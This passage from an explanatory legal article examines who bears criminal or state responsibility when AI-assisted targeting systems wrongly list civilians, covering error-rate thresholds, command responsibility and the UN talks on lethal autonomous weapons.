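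A measured error rate could remove part of that obstacle. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name may never seriously consider that the person could be a civilian, but an officer who has read that 10 in 100 names are wrong cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of the general risk. If an officer deliberately avoided learning the error rate, courts could treat that as evidence that the officer suspected a serious problem.

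### Responsibility for the threshold

The knowledge and the decisions needed for a conviction may belong to different people.

| Person | Decision | Likely knowledge | Main difficulty for a prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the features and reports test results | Error rate in tests | Did not plan any particular attack |
| Officer who sets the threshold | Determines how many people the list includes | Approximate number of wrong names | Did not select any particular victim |
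| Analyst | Approves or rejects a name | Part of the person's file | May not know the error rate |
| Commander | Orders the strike | Result of the review | May honestly believe the target is lawful |

Bo (2025) expects prosecutors to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risks. As of 2025, nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Bo also warns that courts may blame the person nearest to the event. After some aviation accidents, investigators continued to focus on pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

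The officer who set the threshold often knows more about the total number of mistakes than the person who ordered the strike. Ordinary command responsibility may not cover this officer, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a person who ordered a strike by honest mistake may not have committed one. The ICC can convict someone of committing a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent, but the prosecutor must still prove that the officer had the required intent.

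Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) raises a related question with the example of an autonomous weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but is about to hit a bus. If the operator could stop the attack but doesn't, should it matter whether they foresaw this risk or failed to notice it? The same question arises when an officer learns after 100 strikes that 30 killed the wrong person, and leaves the threshold unchanged for the next 900. By then the officer has evidence from the attacks themselves, which is harder to dismiss than an old test result.

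A state may be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, separates state responsibility from the difficulty of blaming individuals. A claim against the state could cover the classifier's features, its threshold and the review process together. The claimant would still have to show that the state broke a rule, so the dispute over whether an honest mistake violates the principle of distinction would remain.

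### What would settle the question

A criminal ruling would be most useful if the court had evidence of what the accused knew about the error rate and how many attacks they had approved. The judges would then have to decide whether knowingly accepting a risk can amount to "intentionally directing" an attack, and whether approving a target list counts as planning an attack. If they acquitted only because evidence was missing, both questions would remain open.

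A state could answer part of the question sooner by publishing its own position. It could specify in its military manual whether legal advisers must assess the expected number of mistakes across a whole target list, who must approve a change to the threshold, and at what error rate the force stops using a method. One state's position would not bind others, but similar statements by several states could influence how lawyers interpret "an attack" and "indiscriminate".

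The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have touched on this issue without resolving it. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It calls for realistic tests and measures against automation bias, but does not mention reliability or error rates. It also proposes limits on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. Such a limit would also restrict the expected total number of mistakes, so that at an error rate of 5%, a cap of 20 engagements would keep it to one.

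The experts' final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, characterises autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This seems to exclude software that only proposes names. However, Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording could cover separate components of a targeting network. A program that analyses phone data might then need a legal review if its results could feed into an autonomous weapon.

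The report's legal effect is limited. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new obligations. Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). But in November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. They decide by consensus, so any state can block an agreement.

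Separate UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, had a wider subject, which makes them better suited to discussing target lists that humans approve. However, they were informal and did not themselves negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, draws on the organisation's research into Israel's digital tools in Gaza.
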